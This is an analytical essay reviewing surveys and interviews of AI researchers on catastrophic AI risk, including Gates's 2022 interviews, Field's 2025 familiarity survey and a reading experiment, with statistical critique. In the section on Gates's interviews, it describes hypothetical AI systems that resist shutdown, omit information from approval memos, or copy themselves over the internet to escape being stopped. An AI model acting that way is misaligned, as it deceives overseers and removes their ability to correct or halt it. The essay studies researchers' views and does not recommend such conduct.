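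The 71% and the 41% beside it are not reliable enough to use as evidence until someone recounts the responses. The medians are safer. The 5% medians for an extremely bad outcome fit the survey's totals, and AI Impacts repeated the low-thought group's 5% median for extinction in its FAQ. The high-thought group's 9% median for extinction has no published margin of error, but nothing else in the published results contradicts it.

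The link is much stronger in the published shares than in the reconstructed ones. If we leave out the middle group and score each person 1 or 0 for belonging to the high-thought group and for giving an estimate of at least 10%, the published shares imply a correlation of about .36 and the reconstructed shares about .07. The gap between the reconstructed shares, 34% and 41%, would have a 95% confidence interval of about two to twelve percentage points, so it probably isn't chance, but prior thought would account for less than 1% of the variation.

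### What a weak link with prior thought could mean

Estimates could be weakly correlated with prior thought about advanced AI but more strongly correlated with familiarity with alignment concepts. If people who had thought more gave higher estimates only because they were more familiar with the concepts, the correlation between thought and estimates would equal the correlation between thought and familiarity multiplied by the correlation between familiarity and estimates. Field asked about familiarity directly and found a correlation with estimates of about .23. If the correlation between thought and familiarity were .3, the product would be about .07. ESPAI did not measure familiarity, so the .3 is only an illustration, but it shows that the two surveys could both be right.

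Grace and colleagues' grouping of the answers may also hide a stronger link among the most interested people. Only 10.3% of respondents, about a quarter of the high-thought group, said they had thought "a great deal" about social impacts. If, for example, 60% of them and 35% of those who had thought "a lot" gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, the combined share would still be about 41%. Splitting the responses into all five levels would show whether estimates rise steadily with thought or jump among those who had thought "a great deal."

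Such a jump would not show that thinking more had raised anyone's estimate. Grace and colleagues warn that "people who think a lot may do so because they are concerned", although they presume that more thought also improves predictions. Selection can also occur when researchers who find the arguments unconvincing early on stop reading about the subject. They may later report having given it only a little thought, despite understanding the concepts well.

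Müller and Bostrom found a gap of about 15 percentage points between groups recruited mostly through specialist conferences and groups of technical researchers. Within the single population that ESPAI sampled, the gap between researchers who had thought more about the subject and those who had thought less appears to be much smaller. This is some evidence that the 2012 gap came partly from who attends such conferences. The comparison is rough, however, because Müller and Bostrom reported means, while Grace and colleagues reported medians and shares for these groups. Also, many people at the AGI conferences had made the subject their work, whereas an ESPAI respondent needed only to have views of their own to count as having thought "a lot".

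## Interviews with 97 researchers on whether the arguments are valid

ESPAI's question about prior thought doesn't mention any concept from AI safety, but Vael Gates's interviews covered two. In February and March 2022, Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers, described the alignment problem and instrumental convergence to them, and asked what they thought of each argument. Slightly more than half accepted each one. Most of those who accepted the alignment argument had never heard of AI alignment, and those who had heard of it were only a little more likely to accept the argument.

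### The interviews

According to the project's page, *Interviews*, 92 of the interviewees were randomly selected from 2021 submissions to the NeurIPS and ICML conferences. The other five came from recommendations, and Gates wrote in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* that they had thought about alignment "uncommonly much". The sample was mostly junior, with 38 PhD students and a median age of about 30.

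Gates (2022) described the method in a talk at Stanford, *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI*. The invitation didn't mention risks from advanced AI, because Gates didn't want to attract mainly people who already worried about them. Each conversation lasted 40 to 60 minutes and moved from general hopes and worries to AGI, and then to the two arguments.

Gates introduced the alignment problem with the example of an AI that runs a company. Its owner tells it to maximise profit, avoid exploiting people and not run out of money, but nobody knows how to turn these instructions into mathematics that a system can optimise. Gates then asked about the claim that highly intelligent systems will not optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous.

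The claim about instrumental convergence, which Gates called instrumental incentives, was that highly intelligent systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off or limiting them, and that this is dangerous. In the example, the same AI notices that its plans fail when people shut it down, so it stops them from doing so. If it needs human approval and has to submit a one-page memo, it can leave out whatever might lead to a refusal.

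ESPAI's passage from Russell combined the two concepts, whereas Gates let people accept one and reject the other. But each claim still combined a prediction about how AI systems will behave with a judgement that this is dangerous. When Gates put the claim about shutdown to the audience at Stanford, one person replied, "Yes, on the incentive, unsure of the danger," an answer that a single label of valid or invalid doesn't capture.

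### How many accepted each argument

Maheen Shermohammed did the statistical analysis, according to Gates's later write-up, *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*. For most comparisons, Shermohammed and Gates counted people as accepting an argument if they called it valid at any point in the conversation. By that rule, 55 of the 95 people who responded to the alignment argument accepted it (58%), and 55 of the 91 who responded to the instrumental incentives argument accepted that one (60%).

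Many of the people who called an argument valid also called it invalid at some point. Of the 95 people asked about the alignment argument, 58 called it invalid at some point, but only 40 never called it valid, so at least 18 said both. Of the 91 asked about instrumental incentives, 51 called the argument invalid and only 36 never called it valid, so at least 15 said both. If we count only people who called an argument valid and never invalid, acceptance falls from a majority to at most 37 of 95 (39%) for alignment and 40 of 91 (44%) for instrumental incentives.

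People could have had good reasons for saying both. Some may have accepted an argument in principle but doubted that anyone would build the kind of system it describes. Others may have changed their minds during the conversation, since Gates often argued back when they objected. A few may also have conceded points out of politeness, because Gates clearly found the arguments convincing, and a passing concession counts as acceptance under the rule.

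The labelling of the transcripts adds more uncertainty. One person did most of it, and Gates helped and made occasional corrections but did not check every label. The labelling was not blind, so a labeller deciding whether an ambiguous reply meant "valid" could know that the interviewee expected AGI soon or had read about AI safety. If that knowledge influenced the decision, those answers would look more closely linked than they were.

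Gates told the Stanford audience that researchers had been much less willing to accept the argument about instrumental incentives than the one about alignment. The final counts show no such difference. The talk described 86 of the interviews, before the analysis was finished. Gates may have been remembering how strongly people objected, which a yes-or-no label doesn't record.

Accepting one argument was also at most weakly correlated with accepting the other. Shermohammed and Gates listed every correlation between the main answers that had a p-value below .1, meaning that chance alone would produce one at least that strong less than 10% of the time. This correlation is not on the list, so with about 90 people it must have been weaker than about .18. Inconsistent labelling would weaken any real link, but the result is a reason not to treat acceptance of "the alignment concepts" as a single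 attitude. It also differs from the pattern in ESPAI, where respondents found unintended behaviour much more believable than power-seeking.

### Acceptance among people new to the concepts

Of the 97 interviewees, 74 (76%) had heard of AI safety and 40 (41%) had heard of AI alignment. Gates noted that people who knew the term "AI alignment" couldn't necessarily define it.

The 55 people who accepted the alignment argument included 30 of the 56 who had never heard of alignment (54%) and 25 of the 40 who had (63%). One of these 96 people gave no usable answer on the argument, which could change either rate by at most two percentage points.

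The table compares this gap with two others. Shermohammed and Gates published the last two comparisons as correlations and graphs, but every answer is yes or no, so only one set of counts fits each correlation and the known totals.

| | Accepted the alignment argument if yes | Accepted it if no | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard of AI alignment? | 25 of 40 (63%) | 30 of 56 (54%) | about .1 |
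| Had heard of AI safety? | 46 of 73 (63%) | 9 of 22 (41%) | .19 |
| Expected AGI at some point? | 46 of 72 (64%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | .28 |

The nine-point gap in acceptance between researchers who had heard of alignment and those who hadn't could easily be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −11 to +29 points. The five recommended researchers may also account for some of the gap. If all five had heard of alignment and accepted the argument, leaving them out would reduce the acceptance rate among those who had heard of it to 20 of 35, or 57%.

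People who had heard of alignment were also more likely to accept the argument about instrumental incentives, and to accept both arguments, but neither correlation had a p-value below .1. Gates concluded that people who have heard of AI safety or alignment are "weakly but fairly robustly" more likely to be sympathetic to the arguments. The direction is the same in each comparison, but the comparisons are not independent because they all use answers from the same 97 people.

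Knowing the term was neither necessary nor sufficient for accepting the argument. More than half of the researchers who were new to the term accepted the argument within minutes of hearing it, and 14 or 15 of those who already knew the term never called the argument valid.

We can't conclude from the interviews that learning about alignment makes little difference, because Gates explained the argument to everyone before they judged it. If hearing the argument persuades people, the explanation would have taught the newcomers much of what the others already knew, and the two groups should judge the argument similarly.

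The small gap counts more against the version of self-selection in which people mostly came across alignment because they were already inclined to accept it. If that were true, those who had heard of alignment should have accepted the argument much more often than newcomers, even after everyone had heard the same explanation. The sample is too small to rule this out, but it gives the idea little support.

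### Expecting AGI at all

Expecting AGI predicted people's answers better than having heard of alignment did. Gates described AGI as a very general system, perhaps with the cognitive abilities to replace people in all current jobs, including scientist and chief executive. At some point in the interview, 73 people said that humanity would build such a system, including nine who also said it would not. Another 21 said only that it would not.

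Among people who expected AGI, 64% accepted the alignment argument, compared with 30% of those who ruled AGI out. For the instrumental incentives argument, the figures were 68% (49 of 72) and 35% (6 of 17), which corresponds to the published correlation of .27.

People who accepted the alignment argument seem more likely to have expected AGI than people who expected AGI were to accept the argument. Of the 52 people who accepted the argument and gave an answer on AGI, 46 (88%) expected AGI. But 26 of those who expected AGI did not accept the argument. Gates described expecting AGI as "approximately a prerequisite" for concern about AI risk. It was not a strict prerequisite, since six people accepted the argument while maintaining that AGI would never exist. They may have taken the argument to mean that such a system would be dangerous if anyone could build one.

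Someone who thinks AGI is impossible has little reason to consider a claim about highly intelligent systems carefully, and may call it invalid simply because they expect it never to apply. A broader view of intelligence could also lead someone both to think AGI is impossible and to call the claim invalid. Some interviewees told Gates that human biology or creativity was special, or that intelligence would require a body. A researcher who believes this may find it hard to imagine a machine that plans to avoid being shut down.

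Acceptance didn't rise steadily as people's forecasts became shorter, which suggests that it didn't depend on how close the danger seemed. People who expected AGI in 50 to 200 years were less likely to accept the alignment argument than both those who expected it sooner and those who expected it later, but they were among the most likely to accept the argument about instrumental incentives. The groups were small, and this pattern is probably noise. The difference between people who expected AGI and people who ruled it out is more reliable.

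Because of that contrast, the acceptance rates also depend on when the interviews took place. Gates's script used GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as an example of what AI could do, and researchers who ruled out AGI most often said they couldn't see it coming from current progress. Fewer researchers would probably rule it out today. If that view made researchers less likely to accept the arguments, acceptance should have risen since 2022.

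### Research field and university

Acceptance of the alignment argument varied widely by field. Shermohammed and Gates classified interviewees by field based on their websites and Google Scholar pages. By that classification, 57% of computer vision researchers and 58% of natural language processing researchers never accepted the argument, compared with 30% in reinforcement learning and 18% in a group that covered safety, robustness, fairness and interpretability.

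Reinforcement learning researchers were also more likely than others to have heard of alignment. Their work could explain both findings. They choose reward functions and watch programs exploit them, as OpenAI's boat did when it circled for points, and this could make the argument familiar and believable even to those who had never encountered the safety literature. But no field had more than about 26 people, and the results often changed when Shermohammed and Gates classified interviewees by how the interviewees described their own work. Most deep learning researchers rejected the alignment argument under that classification but accepted it under the other. Gates called the data on fields "way more chaotic" than the rest and didn't trust most of it.

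People at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments. Among 67 people, the rank correlation between accepting both and a university's position in the *U.S. News* ranking was −.37, which is negative because higher-ranked universities have lower numbers. The correlations were weaker for each argument alone, at −.28 for alignment and −.24 for instrumental incentives.

The first of these has a p-value of .002, which would be strong evidence from a single test, but Shermohammed and Gates calculated roughly 370 correlations, between about 30 characteristics and 12 answers, and did not correct for the number of comparisons. If none of the links were real, about 18 correlations would still be expected to have p-values below .05. The actual number was 17 or 26, depending on how fields were classified. If the correlations were also independent, there would be about a one in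 two chance of at least one as extreme as the result for universities. They overlap, so this is only a rough guide, but it is reason enough to treat the result as a suggestion to test in another sample.

### Why researchers rejected the arguments

One of the most common objections to the alignment argument was that developers would solve such problems in the normal course of building AI, though the label for this objection covered very mixed replies. Other researchers said that developers would test systems and catch problems before release, or that nobody would give a powerful system such a badly designed objective. Some thought alignment didn't need to be perfect.

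Another common reply was that people have alignment problems too, since they disagree with one another and often fail to do what others want, yet society survives. Gates answered that most people have far less power than a very general AI might have. People also share a biology and much of their culture, so an AI's values could differ from ours more than ours differ from one another's. One advantage Gates saw with AI is that designers can try to choose its values.

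The most common objections to the argument about instrumental incentives were that designers would avoid a loss function (the measure a system is trained to minimise) that creates such incentives, or that people or other AIs would supervise the system. Some interviewees said people could physically stop it. Gates replied that a system as good at reasoning as a person might foresee this and copy itself over the internet. Others proposed not telling the AI that anyone could shut it down, but Gates thought the AI would work this out while learning about the world.

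Gates had more sympathy for interviewees who said that the failures of future systems are hard to predict. Someone who worried about AI in the 1950s did not know about deep learning and could hardly have made much progress on its safety. Gates agreed that waiting might make sense if AGI is several major discoveries away, but thought AGI might come within a few decades.

Many of these objections are compatible with accepting the concept. A person who expects testing to catch a badly specified objective has accepted that designers can specify objectives badly. One who expects people to supervise an AI may agree that it would have a reason to resist shutdown. They doubt that the problem will remain after the system's developers have worked on it. In a calculation of risk, this doubt affects the probability that safeguards fail. Some of the people whom Shermohammed and Gates counted as rejecting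 an argument may therefore have accepted the concept and disputed only the danger.

The objection about normal progress has gained some support among specialists since 2022. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the safety researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his job because he thought current methods would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of AI-caused extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. He knew the concepts both times. However, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as a document for Anthropic staff, grants that most current language models are "pretty well aligned" but still treats the problem as open.

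In further discussion, 17 interviewees said they worried more about people misusing AI than about AI systems with the wrong goals, and 11 thought AGI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks. Russia invaded Ukraine during the interview period, and Gates thought this had influenced some people's comparisons with risks such as nuclear war.

### No catastrophe estimates

Gates didn't ask for the probability of a catastrophe in the core questions, and the analysis contains no such figure. The interviews can therefore show how recognition relates to endorsement, but not whether people who accepted the arguments thought a catastrophe more likely. AI Impacts conducted separate interviews in which one of the four core questions was the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

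Looking for signs of worry in the transcripts is a poor substitute for asking researchers how likely they think catastrophe is. In *Interview with David Duvenaud*, Gates asked Duvenaud, a machine learning researcher, how likely a great future was. He gave no number at that point, but said that whatever takes over would be "having a great time", while people today would struggle to preserve their values. Earlier he had compared humanity's future position to that of monkeys, who have no say over what people do with their jungles. These remarks might suggest a very high estimate of catastrophe, but when Gates asked him to rate how good his picture of the world in 50 years was from one to ten, he called it "pretty optimistic", because so many people now do terrible jobs and live in misery. Two careful readers could assign him very different probabilities. Field later reused the project's transcripts,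 but reanalyzing them can't provide estimates that the interviewees never gave.

The analysis's closest measure of concern is whether interviewees would work on alignment. Among the 50 who answered both questions, 12 of the 37 who accepted the alignment argument were interested or already doing such work (32%), as were 4 of the 13 who didn't accept it (31%). These similar rates don't show that acceptance and concern are unrelated. Gates tended not to ask this question of people who had dismissed the arguments or ruled out AGI, to avoid frustrating them, so the 13 were probably unusually open-minded sceptics. Interviewees who declined also cited their skills, positions and existing research, which could keep someone with a high catastrophe estimate from changing fields.

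## Field's 2025 survey of familiarity with safety concepts

Field turned the most common objections to AI safety in the transcripts of Gates's interviews into statements that other researchers could agree or disagree with. He also asked those researchers how well they knew several concepts from the safety literature. Respondents who knew instrumental convergence or scalable oversight better tended to be more concerned about catastrophe, but the links were modest, and a handful of worried safety researchers could account for much of them.

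### Who took part and what they answered

Field received 111 responses to about 1,090 invitations, a response rate of roughly 10%. The rate is approximate because he could count invitations precisely only for people who learned of the survey by email. Respondents needed a master's-level understanding of machine learning or at least a year of relevant work, a lower bar than ESPAI's requirement of a paper at a leading venue. Academics had the most experience, a median of about five years in machine learning.

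Field sorted respondents into academia, industry and AI safety. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme, so they had probably read much of the same material.

Everyone rated their familiarity with eight concepts on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". Four were safety concepts: AI alignment, scalable oversight, instrumental convergence and coherent extrapolated volition. The other four came from ordinary machine learning:

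- machine learning algorithms in general
- logistic regression, a simple method for predicting which of two categories something belongs to
- empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data
- Markov random fields, models of many variables in which each depends directly only on its neighbours

The machine-learning concepts help distinguish people who lack safety vocabulary from people who lack technical vocabulary in general. But Field relied on self-ratings and didn't test whether respondents could explain the terms, so a confident respondent with a vague idea of instrumental convergence could score higher than a cautious one who understood it.

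Respondents also rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some were objections, for example that AGI is too far away to worry about, or that safety work slows progress and wastes time. Others were about whether future AIs will have goals of their own, whether people can always turn them off, and whether AIs could have a welfare that matters morally. Field then gave each respondent a randomly chosen short passage to read and asked them to rate some of the statements again. 87 people reached this stage.

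### How well respondents knew the concepts

Alignment was by far the best-known safety concept. Field found that 47% of respondents knew it fairly well or well, compared with 23% for scalable oversight, 21% for instrumental convergence and 8% for coherent extrapolated volition.

For instrumental convergence, 21% of experts chose one of the top two points on the familiarity scale. Field's own summary incorrectly gives this as the share who had "heard of" the concept. Another 16% were in the middle of the scale, so at least 37% knew more than the name. The other 63% had either never heard of the term or only heard of it. Since some of them had heard of it, the total share who had must be higher than 37%. For scalable oversight, 58% were at the bottom of the scale and 19% in the middle.

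Awareness of alignment had probably grown since early 2022, when 41% of Gates's interviewees had heard of it. In Field's survey, 47% said they knew it well, which is a stricter standard. The safety researchers in his sample don't explain the difference. If ten of the 111 respondents worked on safety and all ten knew alignment well, about 42% of the others did too. But the two samples differ in other ways, and respondents may have overrated their own knowledge.

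Whether 63% unfamiliarity is surprisingly high depends on how well AI researchers know other concepts. Almost everyone was familiar with logistic regression, but a little over 40% were unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a standard topic in machine-learning textbooks. Between 26% and 43%, depending on the group, were unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation. Researchers specialise, and many can work without knowing the vocabulary of neighbouring subfields. Instrumental convergence was less widely known than any of the four machine-learning concepts, but the gap isn't large enough to need a special explanation.

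Field also found that the safety researchers knew less about machine learning, especially harder topics such as Markov random fields, and that concerned respondents in general were slightly less familiar with machine-learning and engineering concepts. Plenty of people who know machine learning very well are worried about AI, so it would be weak to argue from these findings that worry comes from not knowing how AI works. But the argument that scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature has the same form, and anyone who rejects one should be wary of the other.

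### How familiarity relates to opinions about risk

Field calculated correlations between familiarity with the safety concepts and five key statements. The one he singled out in the text is the −.23 between knowing instrumental convergence and calling catastrophic risks overstated. He also compared people who knew a concept fairly well or well with everyone else:

| Concept | Statement | Agreement among those who knew the concept | Agreement among the rest |
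|---|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 15% | 41% |
| Instrumental convergence | Future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own | 29% | 41% |

These percentages describe small groups. If all 111 respondents answered, about 26 knew scalable oversight. Four of them thought that AIs can always be turned off, compared with about 35 of the other 85, a difference of 26 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 43). About 24 respondents knew instrumental convergence, and seven of them expected AIs to be mere tools. The difference between them and the other respondents is 12 points (95% confidence interval about −9 to +33), which could easily be due to chance.

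In his conclusion, Field writes that lack of familiarity "strongly correlated" with a lower assessment of catastrophic risk. The correlation of −.23, or about 5% of shared variation, doesn't support the word "strongly". If the answers follow a bell curve, then in a random pair of respondents, the one who knows instrumental convergence better will be less inclined to call the risks overstated about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

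The true link could be stronger or weaker than this. It could be stronger because a single self-rating is a noisy measure of knowledge, a single statement is a noisy measure of opinion, and noise pulls a correlation towards zero. If 70% of the variation in each answer were real and the rest noise, the underlying correlation would be about −.33. The link could be weaker because authors tend to highlight their larger correlations, and four concepts and five statements make 20 possible ones. With no real links, about one of the 20 would still pass the usual test of statistical significance. Field found that several did, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

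### Agreement with statements is not a probability

The title of Field's paper mentions P(doom), but his correlations involve agreement with statements, which can't be converted into a catastrophe estimate. Whether a respondent thinks a risk is "generally overstated" depends on what they think people generally say about it. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% may agree with the statement because the most outspoken people she hears say 99%, while a colleague who puts it at 2% may disagree because everyone in his department treats the idea as a joke.

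The word "catastrophic" is also ambiguous. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, one respondent said that the most pressing current risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways" rather than an evil AI destroying humanity. A person with that view could call catastrophic risks overstated and still be very worried about AI.

Other writers have nevertheless treated the survey as evidence about probabilities. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models how the risk of extinction should affect economic planning, cites Field for the claim that experts disagree about P(doom) partly because they have had different exposure to safety considerations. It also describes his two camps as having a low and a high P(doom). Both readings are plausible guesses, but they go beyond what he measured. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*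 (2025) also cites Field, so how the survey is interpreted matters to more than a few specialists.

The audience survey at Harvard did ask for probabilities. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares report that the 89 matched respondents' prior exposure to arguments about existential risk was not significantly correlated with the estimates they gave before the talk. The respondents were members of the public interested in the subject, not a sample of AI researchers, and they rated their prior exposure only after the event. With so few respondents, the survey would detect a correlation as strong as Field's only a little more than half the time. The result can't refute Field's finding, but it shows that people with more exposure to the arguments don't always give higher estimates.

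### The tool view and the agent view

Field grouped the five key statements into two outlooks. Three express the "controllable tool" view that AIs have no goals of their own, that the risks are overstated, and that an off switch always works. The other two express the "uncontrollable agent" view that sufficiently advanced AIs will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

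The claims in each group support one another. If an AI system is a tool, a failure is a malfunction, and a person can stop the system and repair it, but if it is an agent with goals, it may resist being stopped.

Field also asked when, if ever, people should build AGI. Respondents who wanted to develop more powerful and general systems as fast as possible answered the technical statements very differently from those who thought people should never build AGI. He counts the link between these preferences and views on the seriousness of AI risk among the strongest in his data. This link between two opinions appears to be stronger than the links between opinions and familiarity with the concepts.

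A shared outlook could explain this, or people could be choosing a policy that fits the risk they perceive. Some respondents may also choose the policy first and form beliefs about risk that fit it. For example, a researcher who wants to keep building quickly has a motive to believe that an off switch will always work.

Still, the two outlooks overlap among respondents. Field found that 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, a statement he placed on the agent side. His comparison by familiarity implies that about 39% agreed that future AIs will be mere tools. These shares add up to 116%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 16% agreed with a central claim from each side. They may have been thinking of people misusing a powerful tool, which would be a reason for concern even if AI had no goals.

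The question about moral status doesn't fit the division either. Field found that 57% agreed that some AIs, now or in the future, may be moral patients, meaning beings whose welfare matters for its own sake. Their answers were nearly unrelated to their other beliefs. If respondents had one general picture of AI as either a gadget or a kind of creature, those who agreed would also have tended to hold the agent view. People seem able to think an AI's welfare may matter without thinking AI is dangerous, or the reverse.

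Most respondents barely knew the term instrumental convergence, but 51% accepted the statement about self-preservation drives. That statement is an imperfect test of the concept because it includes the word "spontaneously". In Omohundro's example, a chess robot resists shutdown only as a means to playing more chess, so the drive does not appear spontaneously. A respondent who understands the thesis well might therefore disagree with the statement.

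### Does unfamiliarity explain scepticism?

Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the literature than from disagreement with its premises. He cites the 77% of respondents who think that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. In his view, most experts are already open to the subject, and many of the doubters know it only from cartoonish portrayals such as the *Terminator* films.

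The 77% agreement that researchers should be concerned is better evidence against the importance of vocabulary. Since 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, at least 40% of the sample barely knew the term but still agreed, which is nearly two thirds of those who barely knew it. Their agreement can't have come from knowing this concept well, at least under its technical name.

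Some respondents also explained their doubts by objecting to the premises. One wrote that language models "are non-agential and have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". Another thought that neural networks could never produce AGI. Neither would have much reason to change their mind after learning what instrumental convergence means, because the thesis is about agents that pursue goals and they doubt that today's methods will produce one. Field published only a selection of the comments, so it's unclear from them how common such objections were.

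A weaker version of his claim could still be true despite these points. Some sceptics may hold their view because they have never met a careful version of the argument, even if most people who haven't met one are not sceptics. This would produce a modest negative correlation like the one Field found, but so would self-selection, and the correlation alone doesn't favour either explanation.

### How a few safety researchers could produce the correlation

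The correlation might also come from pooling safety researchers with everyone else. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a guide for writers and reviewers of scientific papers, lists such pooling as a source of spurious correlations. Field's safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with about 3.3 for the other respondents.

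This group seems to have been very small. The average of 1.57 is eleven sevenths, and all the averages Field reports for the group are multiples of one seventh, as they would be with seven respondents. Fourteen respondents could also produce these averages, but only if their ratings added up to an even number every time. More than seven respondents may have known the safety literature from their own work, because people who work on safety at a university could have been counted as academics.

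The correlation between membership and an answer shows how much a group this small could matter. It equals the difference between members' and non-members' average answers, divided by the standard deviation of the answer, times √(p(1 − p)), where p is the group's share of the sample. For the statement about overstated risks, the standard deviation is 1.19, so the averages differ by about 1.45 standard deviations. Membership would have a correlation of −.42 with calling the risks overstated if ten of the 111 respondents were safety researchers, and −.35 if seven were.

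If familiarity and opinion are unrelated inside each group, their correlation in the whole sample equals the correlation between group membership and opinion multiplied by the correlation between group membership and familiarity. With ten safety researchers, the first of these is −.42, so a correlation of .55 between membership and familiarity would produce Field's entire result of −.23, even if knowing the concept made no difference to opinion within either group.

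A correlation of .55 would require the ten to be about 1.9 standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence than the others, which is believable for people on a safety fellowship. The gap would be that large if, for example, they averaged 4.6 on the scale, the others averaged 2, and the standard deviation was a little under 1.4. With only seven safety researchers, the required gap would be about 2.7 standard deviations, close to the most that a five-point scale allows. The next table shows how much of the −.23 would remain within the groups for different gaps in familiarity.

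| Safety researchers' lead in familiarity | Correlation left if there were ten | Correlation left if there were seven |
|---|---|---|
| None | −.25 | −.25 |
| 1 standard deviation | −.13 | −.16 |
| 1.5 standard deviations | −.06 | −.12 |
| 2 standard deviations | .01 | −.07 |

So a group that made up less than a tenth of the sample could have produced at least half of the correlation, though the calculation assumes the group's greater familiarity with safety concepts.

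The comparisons by familiarity allow a rougher check, which assumes that every safety researcher knew both concepts well and disagreed with both statements. This assumption gives them as much influence as possible. Leaving them out would then change the percentages as follows:

| Statement | Everyone who knew the concept | Without seven safety researchers | Without ten | People who knew it less well |
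|---|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn AIs off | 4 of 26 (15%) | 4 of 19 (21%) | 4 of 16 (25%) | 35 of 85 (41%) |
| Future AIs will be mere tools | 7 of 24 (29%) | 7 of 17 (41%) | 7 of 14 (50%) | 36 of 87 (41%) |

Without the safety researchers, the difference over whether AIs will be tools could disappear or even reverse. The difference over the off switch would shrink from 26 points to between 16 and 20, so the safety researchers can't explain all of it. Academics and industry researchers who knew scalable oversight seem to have had less faith in the off switch than their colleagues, but with fewer than 20 such people, the remaining difference could be due to chance. The counts are reconstructed from rounded percentages and could be off by one or two.

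Two sets of figures would show how much of the correlation between familiarity and opinion comes from including safety researchers in the sample. The first is the correlation among academics alone and among industry researchers alone. If it were still near −.23 in both groups, the sample's composition would not explain the result, but if it were near zero, the composition would explain most of it. The second is each group's average familiarity, which would replace the assumed lead in familiarity used in the calculation with a measured one.

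Even then, Field's sample might be too small for a clear answer. If the correlation among the roughly 100 respondents outside safety were −.10, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −.29 to +.10, which includes both Field's original figure and zero. A survey of several hundred academics and industry researchers that also asked for a probability of catastrophe would be much more informative.

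Field's next study offers some evidence that researchers' surroundings affect their views even when everyone has the relevant definitions. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They asked about an intelligence explosion, a process in which AI systems develop ever better AI systems until the process no longer needs people. Eleven interviewees worked or had worked at leading AI companies and nine were academics. The interviewers defined the main terms when they first came up, yet the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers.

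Field and colleagues suggest that closeness to the most advanced systems and cultural differences may have shaped these views. Researchers at the companies regularly discussed such scenarios with colleagues, and their superiors encouraged this. The interviews did not measure familiarity with alignment concepts, and a belief in rapid progress is different from a belief in catastrophe. But the disagreement can't have come from not knowing what "intelligence explosion" means. Regular discussion may still have taught the company researchers things that a definition leaves out, and Field's earlier questions about vocabulary would have measured little of this.

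## What happens when people are shown the arguments

If sceptics doubt the danger because they have never seen the arguments, showing them the arguments should make them more worried. Field tried this with AI researchers and saw only a slight shift, but his experiment was too small to rule out a moderate one. About half of Gates's interviewees later said that the interview had affected their beliefs, but they didn't say in which direction. Two longer projects recorded participants' estimates of catastrophe, which barely changed over weeks or months of argument. But most of these participants weren't AI researchers, and the longer discussions in the second project were between people already known to disagree.

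### Field's reading experiment

Partway through his survey, Field asked respondents to read a short text, which he expected to take less than five minutes. The survey software gave each person one of four at random:

- an excerpt from Stuart Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, the 2014 essay that also supplied ESPAI's statement of the alignment problem
- an excerpt from *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a warning that is mostly about technologies other than AI
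- an excerpt from *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, with a vivid scenario set in the near future
- a *WIRED* article about a way to block malicious uses of AI, which served as the control because it mentions neither AGI nor existential risk

Respondents rated their agreement with statements about AI before and after reading. Afterwards they agreed slightly less that catastrophic risks are overstated, and slightly more that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Neither shift was statistically significant. Aschenbrenner's scenario, a dramatic warning, produced responses similar to those for the *WIRED* article, which is ordinary technology news.

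Field took this as evidence that researchers hold robust worldviews, and suggested that people may be defensive. But only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

Suppose Russell's excerpt caused a half-standard-deviation drop in agreement that the risks are overstated, which is conventionally called a medium effect. On Field's five-point scale, that is about 0.6 points. If he compared the final ratings of 22 Russell readers with those of 22 control readers, the standard error of the difference would be 1.19 × √(1/22 + 1/22), or about 0.36 points. An effect usually has to be about two standard errors from zero to count as significant. This one would average about 1.7, so the experiment would fail to detect it roughly six times in ten.

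Field could make the experiment more sensitive by comparing each person's ratings before and after the reading, which removes lasting differences between people. If the two sets of ratings had a correlation of .8, the standard error would fall to about 0.23 points and the experiment would detect the 0.6-point effect about three times in four. But 0.6 points would be a large effect for five minutes of reading, since six readers in ten would have to move a whole step on the scale. If one in three moved a step, the experiment would detect the shift about three times in ten. To detect a shift of that size four times in five, Field would have needed about 80 readers per text.

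The choice of texts also made an effect harder to find. Field describes only Russell's excerpt as a summary of fears about alignment. An article about malicious uses of AI might itself make people more worried, which would shrink the difference between the control group and the others.

Field's explanation for scepticism also implies, more specifically, that the reading should mainly change the views of people who didn't already know the ideas. About 63% of his respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence. If the proportion was the same in the Russell group, that would be only about 14 people, too few for a useful comparison.

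Another problem is that 24 of the 111 respondents didn't continue past the reading. If some of them left because the text irritated them, those who remained would seem easier to persuade than researchers in general. If one text drove away more people than another, the groups would no longer be fully comparable, even though Field had assigned respondents to them at random.

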